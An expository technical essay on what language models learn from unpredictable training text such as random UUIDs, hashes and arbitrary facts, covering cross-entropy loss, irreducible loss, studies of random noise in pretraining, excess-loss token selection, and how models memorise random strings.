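# What next-token training on fundamentally unpredictable text teaches language models

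## What makes text unpredictable, and for whom?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by making it predict what comes next at every point in an enormous body of writing. Much of that writing is fairly predictable, because grammar, idiom and famous facts recur. But code and web pages are also full of text that no model could predict, such as random identifiers, cryptographic hashes, strangers' phone numbers, news that nobody foresaw and measurements that surprised the people who made them. Training treats these passages like all the others, adjusting the model slightly according to the error in each prediction. The combined effect of these adjustments is far from obvious when no model could have predicted the next character.

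### How next-token training works

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

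The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2, 4 bits for probability 1/16, and zero for probability 1. (Natural logarithms give nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.) The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual token would have had a slightly higher probability. The average penalty over the text is called the cross-entropy loss, and next-token training, or pretraining, repeats these steps many times to reduce it.

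A model with only this training is called a base model. Companies usually then post-train it into an assistant, often by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that post-training may depart from the cross-entropy objective, so the mathematics that follows applies to base models.

### The floor under the loss

Suppose that in some context the token y comes next with true probability p(y), and that the model gives it probability q(y). The expected penalty, summed over all tokens y, is

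L(q) = Σ p(y) log [1/q(y)].

Now 1/q(y) equals 1/p(y) times p(y)/q(y), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So the loss splits into two parts:

L(q) = Σ p(y) log [1/p(y)] + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the next token, which is the average loss a predictor would still have if it gave exactly the true probabilities p. It does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the model's probabilities q, which is the average extra loss from predicting q instead of p.

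The extra loss is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. If we set z = q(y)/p(y), multiply by p(y) and sum over the tokens that can occur, the left side becomes −KL in nats, and the right side becomes the sum of q(y) minus the sum of p(y), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So KL is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q and p agree on every token, which means the loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

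If a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that gives heads a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss, which equals the coin's entropy. A model that gives heads 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 90% has an average loss of 1.10 bits. The 90% model correctly favors heads, but it is so overconfident that it does worse than the model that treats heads and tails as equally likely.

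*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) averages the same identity over all contexts. The entropy part becomes H(Y|X), where X is the context and Y is the next token. This is the irreducible loss. The average divergence is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove.

### A worked example: the version-4 UUID

Nobody can calculate the loss floor for ordinary prose, so researchers estimate it from the losses of real models. For some random identifiers, the calculation takes one line. A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a label that software attaches to files, database rows or transactions. *RFC 9562* (Davis, Peabody and Leach), the internet standard for these labels, prescribes 32 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values (0 to 9 and A to F), and dashes at four set places. In version 4, the random version, the thirteenth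 digit is always 4, the seventeenth is 8, 9, A or B, and the other 30 are filled with random or pseudorandom bits.

When the context makes clear that a version-4 UUID comes next, a perfect predictor gives every hex digit a probability of 1/16 at each of the 30 free positions. It gives the 4 and the dashes a probability of 1, and at the seventeenth digit it gives 1/4 each to 8, 9, A and B. The total loss is 30 × 4 + 2 = 122 bits, about 85 nats, and more data or a larger model won't lower it. If the model reads the digits in larger tokens, the loss per token rises but the total stays the same.

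When all 16 hexadecimal digits are equally likely, favouring one of them raises a model's average loss. Suppose the model gives probability 1/2 to the digit 7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15. Its loss is 1 bit when the digit is 7, which happens one time in sixteen, and 4.9 bits otherwise. The average is 4.66 bits, compared with 4 bits for a uniform prediction.

The example also shows that a model can be calibrated and still be far from the floor, though any model at the floor is calibrated. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of inputs and should be correct on 80% of them. For a language model, the standard can apply to the next token, or to a whole answer after grouping together the different ways of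 phrasing it. Calibration does not require much knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a predictor which ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. On version-4 UUIDs, such a predictor would give the digit 4 a probability of about 9% at every position, because 4 makes up about 9% of the digits. Its loss would be about 127.7 bits per identifier, nearly 6 above the floor, because it doesn't take into account the fixed position of the version digit 4.

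### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians have older names for the two parts of the loss. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the source, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the predictor has failed to learn. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the textbook example of a fair coin, for which no further context or training data would improve on a prediction of 50%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the two kinds of uncertainty match the two parts of the loss exactly if the model is calibrated. The irreducible part is then aleatoric, and the reducible part is the information in the context about the next token that the model does not use. A miscalibrated model's loss also includes a penalty for the miscalibration.

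*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meaningful only within a chosen model of the situation. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic. Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the truth down to two contradictory candidates. A formula that measures disagreement among the candidates gives a high epistemic uncertainty, while one that counts the remaining candidates gives a value close to zero.

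### Four kinds of unpredictable text

The simplest kind of unpredictable text is randomly drawn, such as version-4 UUIDs, lottery numbers, and the API keys that programs use as passwords. A model can learn only the format, so its best prediction gives every allowed value equal probability.

Hashes look much the same on the page, yet no chance goes into them. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns an input of any length into a short string called a digest. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the hash algorithms in its standard secure because finding a message to match a given digest is computationally infeasible. Almost any change to the message also changes the digest, so a model cannot get there by analogy with similar messages. The rule poses two different prediction problems. If the message comes first in the text and the digest follows, an ordinary program can compute the digest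 at once. If the digest comes first, the predictor has to run the rule backwards, and for a long random message there is no known practical way. (For a four-digit PIN there is: hash all 10,000 candidates and compare.)

Arbitrary facts are true and fixed, but they cannot be inferred from patterns. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts learnable regularities such as spelling with facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out if they are missing from its training data. In the paper's formal version, each question has one correct answer, which is chosen uniformly at random, independently of every other question, and then stays fixed. A birthday has 365 possible dates, so a model that has never seen a particular person's birthday incurs a loss of about 8.5 bits when predicting it.

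In the loss identity, those 8.5 bits can count as reducible or irreducible, depending on whose knowledge p describes. If p describes the obituary's writer, who knew the date, it puts all its probability on one day, so the entropy is zero and all 8.5 bits are reducible. If p describes what anyone could infer from the name alone, they are all irreducible. Kalai and colleagues take the first view and call the uncertainty epistemic, because what is missing is knowledge. That seems right, but a model can remove this uncertainty only by seeing the date, not by generalising from other people's birthdays.

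The remaining kind is an outcome that the predictor does not yet have, such as tomorrow's news or the result of an experiment. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses hashes, news and results sections as examples when he argues that prediction can be harder than writing. The best prediction of a UUID digit is trivial to state, but predicting whether a drug trial succeeds is a hard problem that requires weighing evidence, and a model can keep improving at it for a long time while still being unable to name the result with certainty.

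### Context, memory and computation

Whether each of these strings is predictable depends on the reader. A reader can predict a string if they have the right context, have seen it before, or have enough computing power, though not all of these work for every kind of string.

| Text | More context | An earlier sight of the string | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-4 UUID from physical noise | Helps only if it contains the UUID | Enough, if the model stored it | No help |
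| Hash of visible text | Not needed | Enough, if the model stored it | Enough |
| Long random message behind a visible hash | Helps only if it reveals the message | Enough, if the model stored it | Enough in principle, out of reach in practice |
| A stranger's birthday | Enough, if a document gives the date | Enough, if the model stored it | No help |
| Result of a new experiment | Earlier studies help; a later report is enough | Enough, if the model stored a report of it | Improves the forecast |

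The floor on loss is H(Y|X), the entropy of the output Y given the model's input X, so it depends on the context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the floor to information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. Retrieving a document or calling a tool lowers the floor by adding some of that information. Repetition is the simplest case. Even a perfect predictor incurs 122 bits of loss on a UUID the first time it appears in a server log, but if it is clear that the next line repeats it, the predictor can copy it with no further loss.

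Other versions of the UUID look alike to an untrained eye but differ in how predictable they are. According to Davis and colleagues, software builds a version-5 UUID by hashing a name together with a label for the family of names it belongs to. Given those two inputs, its entropy is zero. A version-7 UUID in its basic form starts with a 48-bit timestamp in milliseconds and has 74 random bits. If the context gives the exact millisecond, the floor is 74 bits. If it gives only the day, the timestamp could be any of 86.4 million milliseconds, which adds about 26 bits when all are equally likely and raises the floor to about 100 bits.

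A model can predict text that it memorized during training. Kalai and colleagues remark that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it comes up so often. The date is no easier to infer than a stranger's birthday. Models can likewise memorize an identifier that thousands of people have copied from one configuration file.

The effect of computation is the least intuitive of the three, and the ordinary definition of entropy leaves it out. If Y is a hash of visible text X, H(Y|X) is zero because the text determines every digit. But a model that cannot compute the hash with the computation available per token can do no better than assign probability 1/16 to each hexadecimal digit, which gives a loss of 256 bits on a 256-bit digest. By the identity, all of that loss is reducible, even though this model cannot reduce it.

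Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this dependence into the definition. Their time-bounded entropy is the randomness that remains for the best predictor that runs within a given time. They choose the predictor that minimises program length plus expected loss, so a program that simply lists the answers is penalised for its length. They apply the measure to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If such a generator turns 256 random bits into a million, the ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is almost the maximum, close to a million bits, for any observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).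 Many "random" identifiers are also pseudorandom, since the UUID standard allows pseudorandom bits in version 4, but this makes no practical difference to the model.

Order also affects how predictable text is to a reader with limited computation. A message and its digest have the same total entropy whichever comes first, but such a reader can predict the pair better when the message comes first, because computing a digest from a message is much easier than recovering the message from its digest.

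The proof rests on the conjecture that secure pseudorandom generators exist. They can exist only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nobody has proved that there are any. Particular schemes can also turn out to be weaker than people thought. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, but they do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Claims that nobody can invert a function, or that a model could never predict some text, are therefore claims about present methods and should be dated.

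### Three things a model might learn

There are three main candidates for what a model learns from unpredictable text. It may learn calibrated uncertainty, assigning flat probabilities to digits and dates it cannot know and well-judged probabilities to outcomes it can partly predict. It may learn to confabulate, producing plausible, specific falsehoods, which most papers call hallucination. Or it may learn to model the process that produced the text, such as a random number generator, a hash function, a writer, or an experiment.

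A model whose loss on a version-4 UUID has reached the 122-bit minimum assigns the right probabilities at every position. To do this, it must have learned how the generator behaves, including the fixed 4 and the four options at the seventeenth digit. But if someone asks for a particular file's identifier, which the model has never seen, and it answers by sampling from those same probabilities, it will still produce a well-formed UUID that is almost certainly wrong.

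## What does a model learn from random text it sees once?

Suppose a model in training has to predict the first digit of a version-4 UUID that appears only once in its training data. The best it can do is assign a probability of 1/16 to each possible digit, but training still computes a loss and adjusts the model. A short calculation of that adjustment shows what random text can and cannot teach.

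### One training step on a random digit

The last layer of a language model produces a score z(y) for every token y in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q(y) = exp z(y) / Σ exp z(k),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If x is the token that actually comes next, the penalty in nats is

−ln q(x) = −z(x) + ln Σ exp z(k).

The gradient lists how fast this penalty changes as each score changes. The first term contributes −1 for the actual token x and 0 for the others, and the second contributes q(y) for every token y. The gradient is therefore q(x) − 1 for the actual token and q(y) for each of the others, which is the predicted distribution minus one that puts all its probability on the actual token. Training moves the scores a small step in the opposite direction. If the model gave all 16 hexadecimal digits equal probability and the actual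 digit is 7, the score of 7 rises in proportion to 15/16, and each of the other 15 scores falls in proportion to 1/16.

The average gradient for token y's logit is q(y) − p(y), where q(y) is the model's predicted probability and p(y) is the true probability. The average is over the possible next tokens, weighted by their true probabilities. While q differs from p, the average update moves q towards p. Once they are equal, the average gradient is zero, because updates towards 7 cancel against updates towards other digits. The average gradient for the model's internal parameters is then zero too, because backpropagation multiplies the logit gradients by factors that depend on the context and not on which token followed.

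The individual pushes do not shrink to zero, however. The expected squared length of the gradient is

Σ [q(y) − p(y)]² + 1 − Σ p(y)².

The first sum is the consistent error, which training can remove. The rest comes from chance and remains even when the prediction is perfect. This chance part is 1 − 16 × (1/16)², or 0.94, for a uniform hexadecimal digit, and about 0.02 for a token that the model rightly predicts at 99%. The random disturbance to the scores is therefore nearly fifty times as large for the digit, in squared length, but it averages to zero.

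Ordinary prose does this too wherever the writer had a real choice, and random text is an extreme case. When two words are equally likely to come next, the chance part is 0.5, and it cannot exceed 1.

### Format first, noise afterwards

When an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens is trained on random hexadecimal digits, one per token, the consistent part of the squared gradient is about 0.06 and the chance part is 0.94. A single digit therefore gives very little usable signal, but training averages gradients over many tokens. Averaging over n independent digits leaves the consistent part at 0.06 and reduces the chance part to 0.94/n, which is below 0.01 after a hundred digits. The model should learn the 16-digit alphabet quickly, which alone cuts the loss from 15.6 bits per digit to 4.

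The dashes, the fixed 4, the total length and the quotation mark or line break that closes the identifier are learnable in the same way. Every UUID repeats them, so a thousand identifiers that each appear once still give the same lesson a thousand times. When the model has learned where the randomness starts, which characters it uses and where it ends, only the chance part of the gradient is left. (Whether one particular string leaves a trace that a user could recover depends on repetition and storage capacity, which the next section takes up.)

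Measurements on ordinary text fit this order. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and tracked their loss on a million tokens of unseen text. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the models' output tokens were "the", commas or full stops. Around step 1,000, their predictions came closest to those based on the frequencies of single tokens, and later to those based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. Late in training, the loss also fluctuated more on tokens where it had stayed high, with a correlation of 0.46. Persistent randomness in the text would produce that pattern, although the high-loss tokens in natural text also include many that a larger model could have predicted.

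### Random documents in the training set

The best-known direct experiment is in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages containing about 8 billion tokens, after adding blocks of random tokens that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. They drew these tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, except for about a hundred that they made more frequent because garbled web pages have similar frequency peaks.

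On clean text, 5% noise raised the loss by only about 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. The gap shrank further when Ru and colleagues compared models that had taken the same number of steps on clean data. A larger model, with 774 million parameters, reached a loss of 2.83 nats after 100,000 steps with 5% noise, compared with 2.82 without noise. The loss on the noise itself fell very slowly. Once a model knows the token frequencies, it has hardly anything left to learn about the noise, though Ru and colleagues take the slow fall as a sign that the model struggles to learn the noise distribution.

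These models saw the noise 20 to 25 times during training, which ran for 300,000 steps of 655,360 tokens, about 197 billion tokens in all. Even so, they can't have stored much of it. At 5%, the noise amounts to roughly 420 million tokens of up to 15.6 bits each, or about 53 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits a computer usually uses to store one. The experiment is therefore a reasonable but inexact stand-in for single exposure at the higher noise levels.

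Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that clean text and gibberish never share a context. If the preceding tokens show whether a passage is clean or noise, the best prediction after a clean passage is the same as it would be without any noise in the training data. If α is the share of noise, the total loss is α times the loss on noise plus (1 − α) times the loss on clean text. A model with unlimited capacity would then predict clean text as well as if it had been trained without noise.

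A limited model might still sacrifice some accuracy on clean text in order to fit the noise. Write each average loss as −ln of a probability, p_c for clean text and p_n for noise, and suppose that the sacrifice lowers p_c by a small amount ε and raises p_n by ε/k. The trade reduces the total loss only if

α/(1 − α) > k p_n/p_c.

When k is large, a model can gain only a little on random noise even by getting much worse on clean text, so training does not favor that trade. Ru and colleagues estimate k from their trained models and find it well above one, but the theorem does not determine how large k will be for a given network. They also apply the argument to multilingual models, in which French is in effect noise to English and the two rarely share a context.

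Ru and colleagues warn that random noise may harm later tasks even when the loss barely moves, but their evidence of harm comes from only one kind of noise and one kind of classifier. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal features for four text-classification tasks. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% for the models with 1%, 5% and 20% noise. Accuracy dropped about 1.4 points, to 69.8%, for a different model, whose noise followed a bell curve centred on the middle of the numbered token list, so that a few thousand neighbouring tokens made up nearly all of it. When the classifier was a small two-layer network, that model scored 71.1%, level with the clean one.

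However, the models trained with added noise had a lower loss than the model trained without it on text from arXiv and Wikipedia, which none of them had trained on. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make a model more robust, but they leave the finding for others to explain.

### Random tokens inside ordinary text

Real identifiers usually appear in the middle of code and log files rather than in separate documents. The words before them are ordinary, so the assumption of separate contexts holds only in part.

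Suppose a random token replaces the real one with probability α, and the model cannot tell from the context when this will happen. To be calibrated, it must multiply the probabilities it would otherwise assign by 1 − α, which leaves probability for the random tokens. This adds −ln(1 − α) to its loss on clean text. When α is 0.5, the increase is 0.69 nats per token.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) reports that corrupting 50% of tokens raised GPT-2's test loss from 2.87 to 3.59, an increase of 0.72 nats. Peng and Jin call the model remarkably resilient, and the arithmetic suggests it was even more resilient than that increase implies. According to *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), they corrupted only the tokens the model had to predict and left the context clean. If the replacements came from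 across the vocabulary, about 0.69 nats of the increase comes from the model correctly assigning half its probability to noise, which leaves only about 0.03 nats for anything it failed to learn about English.

Yuan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to a UUID in a file. They replaced 10% of OpenWebText with random stretches of 32 tokens, after which the original text resumed, and trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on about one billion tokens from a set of 1.1 billion, so the model saw little of the noise more than once. Loss on clean text rose by 0.025 to 0.028 nats. The table compares these results with the increase to expect if the noise were impossible to recognise. (It converts the percentages of Ru and colleagues into nats by taking the clean loss as about 2.9.)

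| Experiment | Random tokens | Arrangement | Rise if noise were unrecognisable | Measured rise on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | 5% | Separate blocks | 0.05 nats | About 0.006 nats |
| Ru and colleagues | 20% | Separate blocks | 0.22 nats | About 0.03 nats |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10% | Stretches of 32 tokens | 0.11 nats | 0.025–0.028 nats |
| Peng and Jin | 50% | Single targets, clean context | 0.69 nats | 0.72 nats |

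The harm from training on random text depends much more on whether the model can detect the noise than on how much noise there is. In a 32-token random stretch, only the first token has no random text just before it to signal the noise. A perfect predictor would assign about a 0.3% probability to gibberish starting at the next token, which adds only 0.003 nats to the loss on clean text.

A token is both a target to predict and context for the tokens after it, and Yuan and colleagues tested these roles separately. They replaced about 10% of tokens, either with random ones or with wrong words that were likely under a small language model, and used the replacements only as targets, only as context, or as both. Random tokens did more damage than plausible ones as targets but less as context. A random token is easy to recognise as junk, whereas a plausible wrong word distorts the predictions after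 it. This pattern held in three model families and in every repeated run.

### When noise destabilises training

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) dispute that random text is harmless, arguing that Ru and colleagues tested too mild a kind of noise. Hashes and similar strings use a small set of characters, so Zhang and colleagues drew their random tokens from restricted sets, with only five tokens in some runs, and scattered them through clean documents. They trained for less than one pass over the data, so their experiment tests single exposure.

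A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps. Each setting was run from 20 random starting points. No run on clean data diverged, but many runs with noise did. Divergence was more likely with fewer distinct noise tokens, more noise, and deeper networks. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs. It made almost no difference whether the five noise tokens were very common in the clean text or absent from it.

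The gradient formula does not explain the effect of a small alphabet, because the chance part for five equally likely tokens is 0.8, slightly less than for a large alphabet. Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the attention layers, which compare each token with earlier ones. The scores in those comparisons grew too large, although they stayed well below the levels seen when training fails because its steps are too big. It is still unclear why a small alphabet makes the scores grow.

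QK-layernorm, a known fix that rescales the vectors that attention compares, prevented every divergence in a 540-million-parameter model, even with 70% noise. Among the runs that stayed stable without it, loss on clean tokens still rose steadily with the amount of noise. That agrees with the table above, since it is hard to predict where single random tokens scattered through a document will appear.

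### Corrupted inputs and repeated data

In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied a method that deliberately replaces 15% of the tokens a model reads with random ones, while the tokens it must predict stay correct. The results show when noise can help, but they don't transfer directly to hashes or UUIDs, because the model never learns to predict noise and the method adds no random documents.

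Shin and Kim first used an artificial source with 1,024 symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The true entropy has an exact formula, so they could measure how far each model was from the floor. If the symbol that the model reads may be fake, its best prediction is a blend,

Q = aP + (1 − a)π,

where P is the true distribution after that symbol, π is the average distribution over the whole source, and a is the probability that the symbol is genuine. The noise pulls predictions towards the average. This does the most harm when the next symbol is nearly certain, because P is then furthest from π.

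When fresh data was plentiful, which is the case closest to seeing text once, the noise raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. Noise sometimes helped when the model made about 65 passes over 2 million symbols. Without it, the loss on unseen text reached a minimum and then climbed by several nats as the model memorised the sample. On a source with an entropy of 5.0 nats, replacement noise cut that climb from 4.8 nats to 2.0. On the most predictable source, with an entropy of 1.6 nats, it did not reduce the climb, and the final loss was 0.23 nats worse.

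Results on real text were similar. On 7.4 million tokens of Korean web pages, replacement removed about 35% of the rise in loss over 22 passes, but with a budget of only two passes it raised the loss by 0.06 nats. Replacement lowered the final loss on nine of ten collections, though on two of those the drop was no larger than the variation between runs. It raised the loss on the tenth, a set of census records in a rigid, highly repetitive format. Models still memorised text under replacement, and on the artificial source they could reproduce a larger share of training passages word for word.

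The blending formula does not apply to the gains that Ru and colleagues saw on arXiv and Wikipedia. Their models also made many passes over the data, but their random blocks left the clean passages untouched.

### Skipping tokens that nobody can predict

If random digits supply mostly noise, developers could try to exclude them from the loss. But skipping every high-loss token would be a mistake, because the loss can also be high on useful text that the model has not yet learned. In 2022 Mindermann and colleagues proposed a method for avoiding this mistake, called RHO-LOSS, and in 2024 Lin and colleagues applied the idea to individual tokens in a model called Rho-1. Both methods compare the model being trained with a second, reference model.

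*ssToken* (2025) describes the procedure used for language models. Developers first train the reference model on high-quality text. They then compute each token's excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference model's, and train the current model only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. This favours tokens that the current model predicts poorly but the reference model predicts well. It skips tokens that both models predict well or both predict poorly.

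The loss identity from the previous section explains why the subtraction works. If r is the reference model's distribution, the average excess loss is

KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r).

The entropy cancels out, and with a perfect reference model the second term is zero, leaving only the reducible loss. For a free UUID digit, both models have a loss of 4 bits, so the excess loss is zero and the program skips the digit. A dash that the current model has not learned to expect has a high excess loss, so the program keeps it.

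The reference model is rarely perfect. If it has never seen a person's birthday or learned a difficult piece of reasoning, those tokens look as unlearnable as a random digit, and the method will tend to skip them too. Developers who want a model to learn rare facts therefore have reason to be careful with this method.

Later methods differ in how they treat hard tokens. *MuCPT* (2025), which adapts a language model to text about music, keeps every token but gives less weight to those on which the reference model has a high loss. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does nearly the opposite. It uses no separate reference model and trains on the tokens with the highest loss or predicted entropy, on the ground that easy tokens waste computation. This rule can keep selecting random digits even after the model has learned their format. Bal and colleagues still report that GPT-2 models of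 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters reached a given loss with less computation. The method probably worked because most high-loss tokens in the training text were learnable, so the few random ones did little harm.

Yuan and colleagues found a limit to all such methods. They planted plausible wrong words in the training text and removed the loss at exactly those positions. This undid none of the damage and, on GPT-2, slightly increased it. Labeling the same tokens as unreliable in the model's input undid about 40% of the damage. Skipping the loss removes a token as a target but leaves it as context, where plausible errors do more of their harm. Random tokens do more of their harm as targets, so skipping the loss should help more with them, but Yuan and colleagues did not test that.

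### What the noise costs

A random digit takes as much computation to process as any other token. If 5% of the training text is random, about 5% of the computation goes to processing it, and under a fixed compute budget it displaces the same amount of useful text. Deleting the random text before training recovers all of that computation, but removing only its loss does not, because the model still processes the tokens as context. The displaced text probably accounts for part of the damage that Ru and colleagues measured, since the damage shrank when they compared models trained for the same number of steps on clean data.

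Random text seems to use little of a model's capacity when the noise is easy to recognise. For example, one small set of format rules covers every UUID. Yuan and colleagues' results with 32-token stretches of random text put a rough upper limit on the effect. Of the 0.025 to 0.028 nat increase in loss they measured, about 0.003 is unavoidable because the model can't know when gibberish will start. The remaining 0.02 or so combines the effects of having a tenth less clean text, the extra noise in the gradient and any capacity the model used on random tokens.

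A failed run wastes much more computation, because a developer may lose days of work on thousands of chips. We don't know how often random text causes runs to fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues generated their noise because collecting enough genuine random strings from the web would have taken too much computation, and Ru and colleagues also generated theirs.

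## When does a model memorise random strings?

Suppose thousands of developers have copied a configuration file that contains a particular UUID. Each time a model sees that UUID in training, the same digits follow the same context. The random effects of training on many different identifiers cancel out, but repeated copies of one UUID all push the model toward the same digits, so it gives them more and more probability.

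A model can achieve this gain on a random string only by storing the string. A model that knows just the format still has a loss of the full 122 bits on every copy, while one that has stored the string and recognises the context has almost no loss.

The context must also indicate which string comes next. If a model has stored a million UUIDs and nothing in the text identifies the next one, the model still needs about 20 bits of information to pick it out. It incurs that loss over roughly the first five hex digits and can then complete the rest from memory.

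### Guessing, then memorising

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, studied how models memorise strings they could not have seen before. The researchers made strings of 16 to 1,024 tokens by drawing letters at random from alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters, with one token per letter. They then trained Pythia, Phi and Llama-2 models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same string up to 100 times.

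Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B soon assigned all their probability to the letters used in the strings. They gave each of these letters about the same probability, so the entropy of their predictions rose to its maximum and their accuracy levelled off at that of a random guess. Speicher and colleagues call this the guessing phase. The memorisation phase began after about eight passes through the strings. Entropy fell towards zero and accuracy climbed towards 100% as the models learned which letter came where. They learned the letters at different positions in no particular order.

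Llama-2-13B had no guessing phase on ordinary letters. It could infer the letter distribution from about 100 tokens of context, so its guesses matched that distribution before any training on the string. When the researchers replaced the Latin letters with an arbitrary set of tokens, it went through a guessing phase too. Tests of memorisation have to allow for guessing, since a model that has stored nothing still gets half the letters right in a random string made from only two letters.

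The models memorised high-entropy strings sooner. They finished strings drawn from 13- and 26-letter alphabets first, while Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had still not finished those drawn from 2- and 4-letter alphabets after 100 passes. A string of 1,024 letters holds about 4,800 bits with a 26-letter alphabet and 1,024 bits with a 2-letter one, so the models stored nearly five times as much information in less time. The number of letters in the alphabet was not the cause, because memorisation also slowed when the researchers kept all 26 letters but lowered the entropy by making "a" much more frequent.

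Speicher and colleagues suggest that a short run of letters better identifies the next letter in a high-entropy string than in a low-entropy one. In a two-letter string of length 1,024, each run of five letters occurs about 32 times, with different continuations. With 26 letters, most runs of three occur only once. But strings built to make short runs more informative, with the same overall entropy, were no easier to memorise, so this can't be the full explanation. The size of the training signal may also contribute, since the squared length of the gradient during the guessing phase is 0.5 for two letters and 0.96 for 26.

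Training on one string over and over is very different from normal training, so the researchers also placed random strings inside Wikipedia text. The same two phases occurred, but more slowly.

### Practice makes storage faster

Memorising some random strings makes a model quicker at memorising others. Pythia-1B at first took 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy on a 26-letter string, but took 8 after it had memorised 15 other strings. It forgot old strings as it learned new ones, although it forgot more slowly as it memorised more of them.

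In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, showing some far more often than others. Partway through, they replaced every sequence with a new one. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, because the new sequences were unrelated to the old ones, but it then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences to 90% accuracy after seeing them once. The researchers traced part of this speed-up to particular components of the transformers.

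A transformer layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes that information. In these experiments, the attention heads learned to pass on information that identifies a sequence, in a form that stays the same however much of the sequence the model has read. This skill carried over to new sequences. The feed-forward network stored the sequences themselves. When Nguyen and colleagues put the network's old weights back into the final model, it could again recall some of the sequences it had forgotten.

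So random text can teach a model a reusable method of storing strings, even though its digits have no pattern. But these models were trained only on random bits, and nobody has shown that the hashes and identifiers in ordinary training text teach a large model the same method.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

To measure memorisation, researchers have to separate it from skill. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?". The model may have memorised the answer, or it may be able to multiply.

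Their method uses the fact that a predictor's total loss on a text, in bits, is also the length to which that predictor could compress the text. Let q(x) be the probability that the trained model gives to a text x, and let r(x) be the probability given by a reference model that captures the general patterns. What the trained model has memorised about x is the number of bits it saves beyond the reference:

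M(x) = log₂ [1/r(x)] − log₂ [1/max(q(x), r(x))].

If the reference model predicts the answer to the multiplication just as well, M is zero, and the knowledge counts as generalisation.

On ordinary text the reference is always an approximation, but for uniformly random tokens it is exact. Morris and colleagues drew sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. They trained GPT-2-style models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per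 parameter.

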